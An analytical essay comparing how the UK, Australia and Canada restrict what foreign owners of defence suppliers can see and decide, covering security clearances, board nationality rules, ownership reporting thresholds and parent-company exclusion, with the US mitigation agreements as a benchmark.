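# How the UK, Australia and Canada limit foreign owners' control of defence firms, and what that offers frontier AI governance

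## Why governments limit what foreign owners of defence firms can see and decide

Foreign companies own many of the firms that supply sensitive equipment to the British, Australian and Canadian armed forces. All three governments limit what these owners can learn and decide about secret work. These limits are a form of insulation, meaning rules that let an owner keep its shares and profits but prevent it from seeing protected information or deciding protected matters.

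American officials call the underlying problem foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). It means a foreign interest has the power to direct or decide matters affecting a company's management or operations, whether or not it uses that power. Under the US Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program* (2014), a manual for the officials who handle these cases, a company falls under FOCI if the power could lead to unauthorised access to classified information or could harm a classified contract. The power may come through shares, a contract or some other route. A parent company that has never asked its subsidiary for a secret drawing still counts, because it has the power to ask for one.

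How common foreign ownership is depends on whether one counts companies' legal homes or their shareholders. Of the 23 largest suppliers to the UK Ministry of Defence by spending, ten had their legal home in the UK, eight in the United States, and one each in the Netherlands, Italy, Spain, France and Japan, according to the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Foreign Involvement in the Defence Supply Chain* (2021). Companies with a legal home in the UK can also have foreign shareholders. Across the companies for which the ministry had data, UK investors held on average only 17.7% of the shares.

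### What a parent company can do, and which parts worry a ministry

The parent of an ordinary subsidiary with no defence work holds the votes, so it picks the directors and can replace them. Through the board, or just by asking, it can get accounts, order books, designs and test results. It can move a production line to a sister company in another country, borrow against the subsidiary, merge it, wind it up or sell it. These are normal powers of ownership, and most of them are the reason people buy companies.

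For a defence ministry, the obvious danger is that a foreign owner can call for information from the firm. Huw Walters, the Ministry of Defence's director of economic security, told a hearing on 14 December 2020 that his team asks whether a takeover could show an adversary how British equipment works, and so how to counter it, according to the UK Parliament transcript. The team also asks whether the deal could give the adversary an ability it lacks. This second kind of harm can occur even if the subsidiary holds no British secrets. In 2008 a Chinese railway company bought Dynex Semiconductor, a British chip maker, and press reports ten years later suggested that Dynex's technology could have helped the Chinese navy develop a railgun.

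How much a foreign owner can learn from a simple component is debatable. eXception PCB, a Chinese-owned firm in Gloucestershire, made circuit boards for the F-35 fighter. Francis Tusa, the editor of *Defence Analysis*, told the House of Commons Defence Committee that the firm would have known the g-force, voltages and temperatures the boards had to withstand, and that a good engineer could start to work backwards from those figures to the aircraft's capabilities. Jeremy Quin, then the minister for defence procurement, answered that the firm supplied bare plastic boards and that others added the electronics. His answer doesn't fully address Tusa's concern, which was about the data that came with the order.

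Governments also fear that a foreign owner could interrupt supply by slowing deliveries, closing a plant or letting the subsidiary run out of money. The ministry therefore requires its direct contractors to give advance notice of any change of control, and then checks for risks to supply as well as to secrets. If it finds the risks unacceptable, it can give the work to another supplier, provided one exists.

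A ministry can also lose a capability while its supplier continues to deliver on time. In 2018 the American company General Electric planned to move production of motors for the Royal Navy's Type 26 frigates from Rugby to Nancy, in France. Britain would have lost the plant that made the motors even if the French factory had delivered every one on schedule. The Unite trade union and an earlier Defence Committee objected that classified work would also leave the country.

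A parent company must also obey the law of its home state, which may give it an order it cannot lawfully refuse, even if the company means well towards its British customers. A signed promise to the UK government doesn't remove that obligation. The committee believed that any subsidiary of a foreign company will be subject to influence from outside the UK, however friendly the country. Witnesses worried most about China, where Tusa called commercial companies and the military "inextricably linked". In the UK Parliament transcript of 23 November 2020, defence consultant Michael Formosa added that allies share projects and intelligence with Britain only if they trust its supply chain, so a bad owner of one factory can lose the country partners elsewhere.

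### Two points at which a government can step in

Governments can get at these powers when they clear a supplier for secret work, and again when somebody buys it.

Governments can press foreign owners to accept limits by withholding classified work. A facility security clearance is a government's decision that a company or site may hold classified material. (Australia's nearest equivalent is membership of its Defence Industry Security Program.) In the United States, a company under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) cannot get a clearance until it has put protective measures in place. If a foreign buyer completes a purchase before the government has accepted such measures, officials invalidate the company's existing clearance. The company can then neither bid for new classified contracts nor receive new classified material, which gives owners a reason to settle the measures before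 the purchase is completed.

Investment screening lets a government review a share purchase or takeover and block it or attach conditions. The conditions are often undertakings, which are legally binding promises by the buyer, such as those the British government accepted when Cobham bought Ultra Electronics. Screening can reach a promising start-up that a clearance programme would miss because the firm holds nothing classified. But screening depends on a transaction, so a government has no occasion to screen a company that has belonged to the same foreign parent for thirty years. It can still review that company's clearance for as long as the company does secret work.

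Whichever route a government takes, how much it limits the owner depends on who sits on the board, what the parent company may see and what the state may veto. These have to be assessed separately, because barring the parent from every classified file does not stop it from closing the factory, and a state veto over the factory's sale does not restrict access to the files.

### The American range as a benchmark

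The United States uses a graded set of agreements to clear companies with foreign owners, which provides a useful comparison for the allied arrangements. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which runs the system, describes five instruments in *Mitigation Agreements*. The lightest is a board resolution, used when a foreign shareholder's stake is too small to win a board seat. The directors record the holding and certify that the shareholder will have no access to classified information. If a minority shareholder has a right to a seat, the company signs a security control agreement and appoints at least one outside director, a US citizen with a security clearance. A special security agreement is for a company that a foreign interest effectively owns or controls. The owner keeps its own directors and a direct voice in the business, but outside directors must outnumber them and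 a committee of cleared directors oversees classified work. Access to the most sensitive categories, such as top secret material, may require a separate finding that disclosure will not harm the national interest. Under a proxy agreement, the owner has no voice on the board. Three cleared US citizens with no earlier tie to either company vote its shares and run the business independently, and the limit on sensitive categories no longer applies. A voting trust has the same terms but also transfers legal title to the shares to the three trustees.

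The order of the last two hardly matters, since DCSA describes them as substantially identical, though a 2025 article in Corporate Compliance Insights ranks the proxy agreement as more intrusive. A given shareholding does not automatically lead to a given agreement. The Department of Defense manual lets officials reject or change any plan that a company proposes.

This range of arrangements covers the three questions unevenly. It deals in detail with the board and with what the parent may see, but barely covers state vetoes over business decisions. The vetoes in the text belong to the foreign owner. Even under a proxy agreement, the proxy holders need the owner's approval before they sell a substantial part of the company's assets, pledge its stock, merge it, dissolve it or file for bankruptcy. The government's control comes from choosing who may serve and from its power to withdraw the clearance.

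The range may soon cover more companies. A proposed rule, *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (Federal Register, 2026), would tie the duty to disclose foreign ownership to the size of the contract. According to a summary by the law firm Cooley, *DoD Targets Foreign Ownership Disclosure in Proposed DFARS Rule* (2026), contractors and subcontractors with awards above $5 million would have to disclose who owns them and take any protective measures the department required. Most commercial products and services would be exempt. The department set 6 July 2026 as the deadline for comments.

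### The British dispute over who should own defence suppliers

All of these agreements assume that the foreign owner is acceptable. British MPs and ministers have argued about that assumption.

The Defence Committee began its inquiry during the pandemic, partly out of concern that suppliers short of cash would become easy targets for foreign buyers. It did not object to foreign investment in general. Most of it came from close allies, and the committee accepted that the money had brought jobs, research and trade. But the MPs were troubled that the ministry did not distinguish between countries. Quin had told them that the ministry was "agnostic in terms of particular states", and Walters had said that his team's checks were basically the same wherever the buyer came from.

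The House of Commons Defence Committee concluded that this approach had allowed purchases that put national security at risk. Using a database from the Henry Jackson Society, a think tank, it named six companies with defence business that Chinese-owned firms had bought between 2015 and 2019. They included eXception PCB, Gardner Aerospace, which makes parts for the A400M military aircraft, and Sepura, which makes digital radios. (The report's summary gives the number as nine, but the text names only the six and Dynex.) The committee argued that if ministers could see their supply chain as clearly as they said, they had known about the purchases and judged the risk acceptable. It disagreed with that judgement.

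Ministers may also have been unable to see it so clearly. The ministry admitted in evidence that ownership is harder to trace in the lower tiers of the supply chain, where privately held companies are more common. Quin said the mapping of suppliers was still in progress, with some 37 projects going through it, and that a single Type 26 frigate contains hundreds of thousands of components. Witnesses disagreed about what the ministry had known of eXception PCB. Tusa said it had missed the purchase for six years, until Sky News reported it in 2019. Quin said that someone had flagged the matter to the ministry in 2013, that officials had assessed it and found it reassuring, and that the F-35 programme's partners had been content. The committee's list dates the purchase to 2016, which doesn't fit either account very well.

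Its main recommendation was that the ministry should publish a list of friendly countries whose investment it wanted, and bar all others, including China and Russia, from investing in the defence supply chain. Members of NATO or of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) could form the core of the list, perhaps with other democracies such as Japan. Richard Drax, who chaired the inquiry, told Army Technology that "we cannot afford a laissez-faire approach to our national security and sovereignty."

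The government defended its approach and declined to accept the MPs' recommendations, according to the committee's notice, as reposted by WiredGov. Its answer of April 2021, which the committee published as *Foreign Involvement in the Defence Supply Chain: Government Response* (2021), argued against a list on the grounds that an investor's apparent home country is an incomplete guide to the risk it poses, and that a determined hostile buyer could hide behind a company it owned in a country on the list. Officials would therefore have to examine each case anyway. As evidence that they did so, the government cited recent deals involving Cobham, Inmarsat, Mettis Aerospace and Impcross. It added that it requires companies to restrict classified information to cleared people, whoever owns the shares. In a few very sensitive companies, including BAE Systems, Rolls-Royce and QinetiQ, it also holds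 a special share, which typically lets it cap a foreign holding, restrict disposals or control the nationality of directors.

The possibility of hidden buyers is a good reason not to replace scrutiny with a list of banned countries, but a much weaker reason not to use a list alongside scrutiny. In the same reply, the government said its new screening law would make buyers declare their ultimate owners, with civil and criminal penalties for false statements. A ban could apply to the ultimate owner as easily as a case-by-case review could, and a buyer who lied would defeat either. The main drawback of a list is that it would turn away harmless investors from the banned countries. But when officials have discretion, nobody outside government can tell how well they use it. Ministers assured the committee that they had looked at the threats from Chinese ownership of the companies it had named,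 but they declined to discuss past decisions and gave no findings. On this point the MPs had the stronger argument, even if their remedy was crude.

Both sides did support that screening law, the National Security and Investment Bill, which Parliament passed later in 2021. The law treats buyers from all countries alike, so the government got its way on the principle.

The committee and the government also disagreed about the Rugby factory, which General Electric eventually agreed to keep open under a long-term deal with the ministry. At the UK Parliament hearing in December 2020, John Spellar, a Labour member of the committee, claimed that General Electric had given strong undertakings when it took the business over, that the ministry had declined to enforce them, and that only bad publicity had kept the work in Britain. Walters said his team had not handled the matter. The committee's report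 accused the ministry of "relative indifference". The government denied this, saying officials had worked hard to save the site and had kept quiet because of commercial confidentiality. Its reply did not address the undertakings, so Spellar's claim remains an allegation that nobody has publicly rebutted.

The list of friendly countries would not have helped at Rugby, because General Electric is American, the work was going to France, and both countries would be on any list that started from NATO. Most of the ministry's largest foreign suppliers also come from countries that would be on such a list. There is little doubt that Britain should let them in, so the controls that matter for them are those that limit what an owner can see and decide after buying the company.

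## Clearing a foreign-owned supplier in the UK

A company in Britain must hold a facility security clearance, formerly called "List X", to keep defence material marked SECRET or TOP SECRET on its own premises. These are the two levels above OFFICIAL in the British system. The company also needs a clearance to keep allies' material marked CONFIDENTIAL or above. Each clearance covers one site, so a large contractor may need several. The Ministry of Defence's *Facility Security Clearance (FSC) Policy and Guidance for UK Defence Suppliers* (2024) sets out the terms.

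Version 1.4 of the policy, dated March 2024, appears to be the one in force. The change log on the Ministry of Defence's *Industry Security Assurance Centre* page, which officials revised on 15 April 2026, shows no later version. An older copy of that page, *Defence Equipment and Support Principal Security Advisor* (2025), dates the last change to the policy to 13 March 2024. The ministry's list of notices to suppliers, *Industry Security Notice (ISN)* (2010), which officials were still updating in 2026, doesn't include a replacement either. The ministry also shares guidance with cleared suppliers through a restricted website, so a newer version could exist that isn't public.

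### From sponsor to approval

A company cannot apply for a clearance itself. An organisation with classified work to place must sponsor it, usually through a project team in the ministry. The sponsor can also be another government department, NATO, a foreign government that has a security agreement with the UK, or a cleared company that wants to subcontract work and has the government customer's consent.

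A cleared company that sponsors a British subcontractor fills in a form attached to the Ministry of Defence's *Subcontracting or Collaborating on Classified UK MOD Programmes* (2026). The company lists the subcontractor's parent, every company that holds more than a fifth of the subcontractor's shares or loan capital, and the present and past nationalities of its directors. This gives the ministry some information about ownership in the lower tiers of the supply chain, where it told MPs that ownership is hardest to trace. But the form covers only work at SECRET or above, so a company that makes an unclassified part may never appear on one.

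Companies do not need a clearance to bid, and those that have one get no preference. If Dstl, the ministry's research laboratory, chooses a supplier without a clearance, it then starts to sponsor one. If bidders must hold secret papers on their premises to prepare a tender, officials run the background checks early and grant a provisional clearance. In either case, the ministry will not award the contract until the full clearance has been granted. A foreign owner can therefore compete for the work before accepting the security terms, but must accept them before the contract is awarded.

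The Industry Security Assurance Centre (ISAC), a unit of the ministry, handles the application. The company gives details of its ownership, contracts and board. According to ISAC's *Industry Personnel Security Assurance Accreditation and Ongoing Assurance Guide* (2021), officials ask about ownership to assess how much control others have over the people with access to classified information. The company must provide personal details for its directors and any individual who holds more than a fifth of its shares or loan capital. A director is anyone on the board with a vote or decision-making rights, so a parent company cannot exempt someone from this requirement by giving them a non-executive title.

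ISAC then asks other organisations about the company's competence and reliability. The current policy doesn't name them, but the old List X guidance, the UK government's *Industrial Security* (2018), listed the Security Service (MI5), the export control office and HM Revenue and Customs. Under that guidance, officials might also consult security authorities abroad if a company had foreign owners or directors, which could delay approval.

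Officials also have to decide whether the company is under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). The British definition is close to the American one, but the harm in question is to the UK's national security interests. The Ministry of Defence gives five factors for judging this:

- any evidence of economic or government espionage against the UK
- any record of unauthorised technology transfer, or of enforcement action
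- the type and sensitivity of the material the site will hold
- the nature and extent of the foreign ownership, control or influence
- how much of the company a foreign government or other party owns or controls

This test is loose. The fourth factor is circular, since it uses the extent of foreign control to decide whether there is any. The policy sets no weights or thresholds, and a finding of foreign control has no fixed consequence. The published British policy has a rule about the nationality of the board, standard security conditions in the contract, and a general instruction to officials to satisfy themselves that neither the owner nor the non-British directors can exert control. It has no graded agreements like the American ones.

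The company must also appoint people to be responsible for security. One board member serves as the board-level contact and must obtain and keep a personal security clearance. The contact must be British, though dual nationals qualify subject to unspecified restrictions, and should be senior enough to enforce standards and correct failures. The contact's duties include approving the company's security instructions, supporting the staff who carry them out and telling the ministry about changes of ownership. Below the board, a facility security controller runs security day to day and a personnel security controller decides which employees to put forward for vetting. Both must be British and cleared, and one person may do both jobs. The company must also have a cyber security officer, but the policy states no nationality requirement for that post. None of these people has to be independent of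 the parent company, and the full board keeps contractual responsibility for the government's material.

An ISAC adviser reviews the site's locks, computer systems, management and procedures, and tells the company what to improve. If the checks have raised concerns about the company or its directors, officials assess the risk and record why they granted or refused the clearance. Once officials are satisfied, ISAC confirms the clearance to the company in writing and informs the local police. The ministry charges no fee, but the company pays for any building work or new equipment.

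The contract is the main safeguard against a foreign parent seeing classified drawings. For work at SECRET or above, the Ministry of Defence inserts a standard condition, DEFCON 659A, and sends a security aspects letter listing the classified parts of the job. The ministry's *Security Aspects Letters and Contractual Security Conditions* (2026) requires the supplier to sign an acknowledgement of the letter before work begins. Information from the contract may go only to people who are cleared, need it for their work and have authority to work on the project. These rules also apply to an engineer from the parent's head office abroad, who needs the customer's approval to see classified material at the subsidiary. The ministry normally asks for the request, with official proof of the engineer's clearance, 20 working days in advance.

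### The half-British board

The board rule has three parts:

1. At least half of the "Board of Directors or UK Management Board" must be British nationals who legally reside in the UK. Dual nationals count if one of their nationalities is British, again subject to any restrictions.
2. If British and other directors are equal in number, the chair must be British and have a casting vote.
3. The ministry may require a British majority where contracts concern critical national infrastructure, or where the site must hold particularly large quantities of classified material.

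The Ministry of Defence repeats the first part in its passage on foreign-owned suppliers, as a way to reduce the owner's influence. But all three parts are among the minimum criteria for every supplier, so a subsidiary of an American or Chinese group must meet the same published numbers for its board as a company whose shareholders are all British.

For a board of eight, the rule works out as follows. "Foreign" here means without British nationality.

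| Board of eight | Does it meet the published rule? |
|---|---|
| Three British directors living in the UK, five foreign directors | No. Three is fewer than half. |
| Three British directors living in the UK, one British director living in Paris, four foreign directors | No. The director in Paris has the nationality but not the residence. |
| Four British directors living in the UK, four foreign directors, foreign chair | No. An evenly split board needs a British chair. |
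| Four British directors living in the UK, four foreign directors, British chair with a casting vote | Yes, unless the ministry requires a British majority. |
| Five British directors living in the UK, three foreign directors | Yes, whoever takes the chair. |

The casting vote matters only in a tie. If all eight directors attend and split by nationality, the British chair breaks the tie and the British side wins. If one British director is absent, the foreign directors win by four votes to three, and if one votes with them, they win by five to three. The policy sets no quorum that would stop the board from meeting without its British directors.

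The 2018 List X guidance required an evenly split board to have a British chairman but did not provide for a casting vote, so the chairman of an eight-member board could be unable to break a tie. The current rule is stricter on this point, and it also adds critical national infrastructure to the grounds for requiring a British majority.

Elsewhere the wording has become looser. In 2018 the UK government counted only directors and offered no "UK Management Board" as an alternative. It also told departments to limit the number of foreign nationals whom a parent transferred to its British subsidiary, and to approve that number after consulting the customer. The 2024 policy has no such limit. This may be a loss, because a parent can learn a good deal through managers it places in the subsidiary, without outvoting the board. The ministry still requires transferred staff to have clearance and a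 need to know before they see classified material.

### Reporting a new foreign shareholder

After approval, the company must tell the ministry about changes that could affect its security. It must report at once, and if possible in advance, any proposed foreign acquisition that would raise a foreign interest's holding to 5% or more of the company's stock. It must also report any change to the board, and any case where a non-British person gets a post, or buys enough shares, to influence who works on classified projects.

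The 5% threshold is low enough to alert officials well before a shareholder can control the company, and it is far below the one-fifth threshold in the application form. The form does not require personal details for an individual foreign investor who holds 12% at the time of the application, but one who builds up the same stake after clearance triggers a report on reaching 5%. The policy does not specify whether to add together the holdings of connected investors, so two funds with 4% each and a common backer might not trigger a report. ISAC's wider checks may still catch the existing 12% holder and the connected funds.

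A report leads to new checks, because ISAC repeats them whenever the ownership or the structure of the executive board changes, but it doesn't give the ministry a veto over the purchase. Before a new owner can take over the company's government contracts, the customer and ISAC must be satisfied that the owner will protect classified material and that the company still meets the criteria for clearance. Cleared suppliers also count as critical suppliers to government under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, the screening law.

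The company must also give notice before it closes a cleared site or moves classified work to another one. The stated purpose is to arrange for the disposal of classified material and complete the security procedures. The clearance policy doesn't oblige an owner to keep a British factory open.

### How far the rule restrains an owner

Suppose an American group owns a British subsidiary with eight directors, four of them British. The British directors all live in the UK, and one chairs the board with a casting vote. All four are employees of the parent, which pays them and decides whether to promote them. This board satisfies the published rule, and one of the four can serve as the board-level contact. An American special security agreement would not allow the same board, because it has no independent directors.

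A director's nationality is a poor guide to their independence from the foreign parent, since a British executive of the parent may have more reason to please it than a foreign director with no ties to the group. The parent can also replace a British director who opposes it with another who does not. It has to report the change, and officials can object to the new director. The Ministry of Defence tells officials to assess the "composition and acceptability" of the directors, so they could reject a board of four company loyalists even if it had enough British members. How often they do so is unknown. The ministry treats even the fact that a company holds a clearance as sensitive, and forbids suppliers to publicise it.

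Company law only partly limits a foreign parent's control. Under the Companies Act 2006, directors owe their duties to the company. They must exercise independent judgement, so a director employed by the parent may not simply take its orders. They must also promote the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders, and in a wholly owned subsidiary the parent is the only shareholder. If the parent wants to move a production line abroad, a British director who votes for the move may be acting properly. The board must keep its security promises to the ministry, but being British does not oblige a director to put the ministry's interests before the owner's on ordinary commercial questions.

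The weakest part of the wording is the term "UK Management Board", which the policy doesn't define. In many groups a management board runs the business from day to day, while the directors keep the legal power to overrule or abolish it. Read literally, the rule allows a company to qualify with a half-British management board under a mostly foreign board of directors. Every cleared supplier must also pass a separate assessment of how it looks after its vetted staff, for which the Industry Security Assurance Centre (ISAC) requires at least one British director living in the UK. A board of eight could therefore have up to seven foreign directors. ISAC might well refuse such an arrangement, and the ministry may have added the phrase only to suit groups whose main board sits abroad. But the current text doesn't require the management board to control anything, and it leaves unclear whether the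 casting vote applies there.

Still, there is a good case for a rule this simple. It costs an owner very little, because the owner can fill the seats with people it already employs and doesn't have to recruit outside directors, negotiate a bespoke agreement or pay trustees to run the business. Officials can quickly check compliance on the public register, Companies House, which records each director's nationality and country of residence, and they don't have to judge anyone's loyalty. An owner knows before it bids what board it will need. The rule also makes at least some of the people responsible easy for British authorities to vet, and to bring before British courts if a breach leads to a prosecution under the Official Secrets Act.

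This rule may be enough for many suppliers whose owners are in close allied countries. The contract and the personal clearances protect the secrets, and the British directors give officials someone to call. The rule helps much less when officials are worried about the owner itself, because an owner determined to use its power can choose directors who will go along with it. Even the strongest requirement in the published rule, a British majority on the board, allows the parent to employ every member of that majority. Ministers who want directors independent of the owner have to ask for them separately, for instance as a condition of a takeover.

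## Clearing a foreign-owned supplier in Australia and Canada

The main Australian and Canadian rules for clearing suppliers have no equivalent to Britain's half-British board. In Australia, a supplier declares its foreign ties, officials rate them, and one senior Australian in the company is responsible for security. Canada screens the people who control the supplier. If the supplier keeps classified documents on its premises, its parent company must also hold a clearance or formally give up access to those documents.

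### Joining the Australian program

Suppliers in Australia join the Defence Industry Security Program. Its terms are in Control 16.1 of the Australian Department of Defence's security manual, the *Defence Security Principles Framework* (2025). The control was last revised in substance in September 2024. According to its change log, the current version, dated 29 January 2026, changed only the label for who may read it.

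A company must join the program if it needs access to material classified PROTECTED (the level below SECRET) or above, if it supplies, stores or transports weapons, or if it provides security at defence bases. A contract or the government's decision on a foreign takeover can also require membership. Companies whose staff handle classified material only inside the department's buildings and on its computers are exempt, so a foreign-owned consultancy that works this way avoids the program's ownership check unless its contract requires membership.

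To be eligible, a company must have an Australian business registration, be solvent and meet the security standards for its level. It also needs a chief security officer and a security officer who can obtain clearances, though one person may do both jobs. Officials also check for dealings with terrorist organisations, sanctioned governments and people on the foreign ministry's sanctions list. Foreign ownership does not itself disqualify a company, so an American group's wholly owned subsidiary in Adelaide can apply on the same terms as its Australian competitors. The American parent cannot join without an Australian registration, but it may be able to work on classified contracts if Australia recognises its American accreditation under a security agreement.

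An Australian supplier, unlike a British one, needs neither a sponsor nor a contract to apply for clearance. A company without a defence contract should apply for the lowest level of clearance, and a company that wants a higher level has to justify it. The department can therefore learn who owns a small firm before the firm handles any secrets, but only if the firm chooses to apply.

Membership has four levels in each of four areas: governance, personnel, physical security, and information and cyber security. A company may hold different levels in different areas, but its governance level must match its highest level in the other three. Australian clearances, from lowest to highest, are Baseline, Negative Vetting 1, Negative Vetting 2 and Positive Vetting.

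| Level | Highest material the company may handle | Clearance for the main security officer |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | OFFICIAL: Sensitive | At least Baseline |
| 1 | PROTECTED | Negative Vetting 1 |
| 2 | SECRET | Negative Vetting 1 |
| 3 | TOP SECRET | Negative Vetting 2 |

The higher levels require more secure buildings and computer networks. The published rules on ownership are the same at all four levels. However, the department adds further controls for its special access programs, which protect a few very sensitive capabilities.

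### The Australian ownership check

Every applicant goes through a check for foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). According to the Australian Department of Defence's *Foreign Ownership Control and Influence (FOCI)*, a fact sheet for industry, the company must declare its foreign directors, board members, shareholders, revenue, investments and agreements with foreign persons. Revenue and agreements matter because a company with only Australian shareholders can still depend on one foreign customer. Members must submit a new declaration when their foreign ties change or may soon change. Neither the control nor the fact sheet sets a percentage threshold like the 5% in the British policy.

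The fact sheet defines foreign control more widely than the American definition does. It covers a foreign interest's power over a company "whether or not exercisable", which seems to include an option to buy most of the shares in three years. It also covers power that could harm national security in ways other than a leak or a damaged contract. Control 16.1 has a shorter definition without these additions.

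The check produces a rating, which the officials who manage defence contracts can look up through a contact in their part of the department. The department says the assessments are meant to help these managers judge the risk of buying from a company. A company can therefore lose a contract because of foreign ownership but keep its membership. Giving managers this discretion is sensible up to a point, since the same rating may matter less for uniforms than for submarine parts. But managers also want their equipment on time, and the fact sheet neither explains the scale nor sets a rating that should stop a purchase.

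The department also refuses membership to a company if it is concerned that granting it would be against the national interest or the department's own interests. It may consider the company's past business with states whose interests conflict with those of Australia or its allies, the company's reliance on international supply chains, and anything else that seems relevant. The company can respond in writing before the final decision and ask for a review afterwards.

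It is less clear what a foreign owner could do to avoid a refusal. Neither Control 16.1 nor the fact sheet lists measures to reduce foreign control, such as a quota of Australian directors, independent directors or something like an American proxy agreement. The department can restrict a company to a lower level of membership or require it to enter an "uplift and remediation program", but the control presents these mainly as responses to weak security. The framework may include other measures that aren't public, since the department publishes only three of its principles. Members can read the rest, and other Australian businesses can request access if they justify it. A foreign buyer who has only the public rules can't tell how much control it would have to give up, whereas in Britain it can at least check the quota for British directors.

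### The chief security officer

The clearest requirement for a foreign-owned company is to appoint a chief security officer. The officer must sit on the board or in senior management, have the power to carry out security policy and commit staff and money to it, and be able to hold a clearance that matches the company's membership level. The officer is accountable for protecting classified material, completing the annual security report and telling the department about changes in ownership or control, but may delegate the daily work to the security officers.

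An annex requires the "CSO and/or SO" (the chief security officer and the security officer) to be Australian citizens. Read literally, this might mean that only one of them has to be a citizen, but the loose drafting probably makes little difference because both must be able to obtain clearances, which Australia normally gives only to citizens.

The Australian Department of Defence does not require the chief security officer to be independent of the foreign owner. The owner can have the company appoint a loyal executive and replace one who is too strict. The company then has 14 business days to notify the department in writing, so officials may hear about the dismissal after it has happened. The officer's authority also covers only security. If the owner decides to move a production line overseas, the officer can insist that classified drawings stay behind but has no power under the control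 to stop the move.

A minor rule about email may inconvenience a multinational more than the citizenship rule does. Members must use email systems hosted in Australia to deal with the program, so a subsidiary on a group-wide system run from the parent's headquarters would need a separate one.

### Who must pass screening in Canada

Public Services and Procurement Canada, which buys for the federal government, runs the Contract Security Program. Canada's current rules are in the department's *Contract Security Manual* (2020), but contracts dated before 12 August 2020 still follow its *Industrial Security Manual*.

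The program grants companies a designated organization screening for "protected" information, which is sensitive but not classified for national security, and a facility security clearance for classified information. The screening lasts up to two years and the clearance up to one. The department renews them only if the company has a contract with security requirements, takes part in an international program or is bidding for such work. Until 2022, an approved sponsor could register a company that was not bidding for anything. The volume of requests caused delays, so the department announced in *PN-106R1* (2022), a notice to its procurement officers, that it would tie screening to active procurements. Canadian officials therefore usually look at a supplier's owners once there is a contract to bid for, which may be later than when Australian officials do so.

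Under the Canadian manual, a company also cannot get a screening or a clearance if it has a direct, intermediate or ultimate owner from a country that is not in NATO "or does not have a bilateral security instrument" with Canada, meaning an agreement on protecting each other's secrets. Read literally, this requires the country to pass both tests, which would bar Australian owners because Australia is not in NATO. The department more likely means that passing either test is enough. The passage also gives no minimum stake, so it is unclear whether one small shareholder from an ineligible country would disqualify a listed company.

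This rule is close to the list of acceptable countries that British MPs asked for and ministers rejected. Canada applies the rule to the ultimate owner, which partly meets the ministers' objection about hidden buyers, but officials still have to be told truthfully who that owner is. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Organization screening*, apparently an earlier text of the manual's third chapter, doesn't contain the rule, so the department probably added it later.

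Once officials accept the owner's country, and before they grant a facility security clearance, they decide which people count as the company's key senior officials. Those people must pass security screening. According to a law-firm article on JD Supra, the old manual left this category open-ended. The current manual defines it as the company security officers, the owners, and any officers, directors, executives or partners in positions of control or influence over the company. Officials can also ask to screen anyone else with control or influence, whatever their title. A personnel security clearance assesses a person's loyalty to Canada and requires ten years of verifiable background history. Some key senior officials may provide a foreign security assurance instead.

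The company security officer must be a Canadian citizen, work for the company and be physically located in Canada. The old manual also accepted permanent residents. The officer reports on security to cleared Canadian key senior officials, so the company in effect needs at least one such official. But the manual's chapter on screening does not reserve any share of board seats for Canadians.

A company can sometimes exclude an official from classified material instead of having him cleared. Under the old manual, the department could temporarily waive the clearance requirement for some key senior officials when it urgently needed to clear a company, including when a takeover had brought in new officials and the company had to continue its contracts. The company then had to keep those officials away from classified material. The department would not normally waive the requirement for a president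 or chief executive. The practice seems to have survived in some form, because the current manual lists access by an official who has signed an "exclusion attestation" among the grounds for suspending a clearance.

### Excluding the parent company

The same approach can apply to a whole parent company. If a subsidiary wants permission to store classified material at its own site, its parent must either hold a facility security clearance at the same level or accept exclusion from the subsidiary's classified material. This rule doesn't apply if the subsidiary's staff only read classified files at a government office. Only Canadian companies can get a clearance from the Canadian program, as the law firm Fasken explained in *It Was Just a Simple Corporate Restructure* (2023). A foreign parent would need an equivalent clearance from its own government, so exclusion may well be easier.

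The old manual requires three documents to exclude a parent company. The first is a resolution by the parent's board, for which the department has archived a template, the *Resolution of exemption of parent organization form*. The parent's secretary certifies that the board met with a quorum and resolved that the parent's officers and directors, "as such", will not require or have access to protected or classified material in the subsidiary's custody. The board also gives the subsidiary full authority to act independently of the parent in all matters related to safeguarding that material. The resolution's stated purpose is to exempt the parent from needing its own clearance.

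The words "as such" seem to limit the promise to people acting in their role at the parent. Someone on both boards could argue that she saw a classified drawing as a director of the subsidiary. She would still need a personal clearance and a need to know, but the form does not stop the parent from putting her on both boards.

The parent's resolution also covers only its officers and directors, so its literal terms don't cover an engineer at head office. The non-disclosure certificate closes this gap because an officer or director of the subsidiary certifies in it that the subsidiary will not disclose protected or classified information to the parent organisation.

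Finally, the subsidiary's board passes a resolution that notes the parent's exclusion and excludes the parent, and the subsidiary's secretary completes the form. An American sample with the same title, *Subsidiary Board Resolution Noting Parents Exclusion and Resolution to Exclude Parent Organization*, shows what such a resolution can contain, though the Canadian wording may differ. The American board resolves that the parent's officials shall have no access to classified information in the subsidiary's custody, acknowledges the parent's own resolution, and records that the exclusion will not harm the subsidiary's security policies or its performance of classified contracts. In Canada, the exclusion takes effect only when the department formally approves it, after deciding that there is a valid need.

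The three forms are still part of the rules for contracts dated before 12 August 2020, but it is less certain that companies use them for newer contracts. The current Public Services and Procurement Canada manual keeps the choice between clearance and exclusion, and adds that officials may recommend exclusion "in certain cases", but its chapter on screening doesn't name any of the forms. The archived copy of the parent's resolution carries a notice that the new manual has replaced it. The exact promises a parent makes today are therefore unconfirmed.

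### What exclusion stops and what it leaves open

Suppose a group in an eligible NATO country owns a Halifax company that makes sonar and stores Secret drawings for the Canadian navy. Both boards have signed the old forms. The group's chief engineer asks for a drawing to use part of the design in another product. The Halifax company must refuse. It can also decide where to lock up the drawings and which cleared employees may read them, because the parent has given it independent authority over safeguarding.

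The parent then votes its shares to remove the director who was firmest about refusing, which the resolution doesn't prevent. The company has to report the change, and officials may insist on screening the new director, but they would be checking whether that person can be trusted with secrets. They would have no particular reason to ask whether the old director was removed for being too independent.

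The parent can also cut the sonar budget by half. It may have less freedom to cut spending on guards and safes, since underfunding security arguably interferes with the subsidiary's duty to safeguard the drawings. But the resolution guarantees only the subsidiary's authority, not its funding. The parent can still ask for unclassified accounts, sales forecasts and delivery dates, and it might learn something about the secret work from a sudden delay in those figures.

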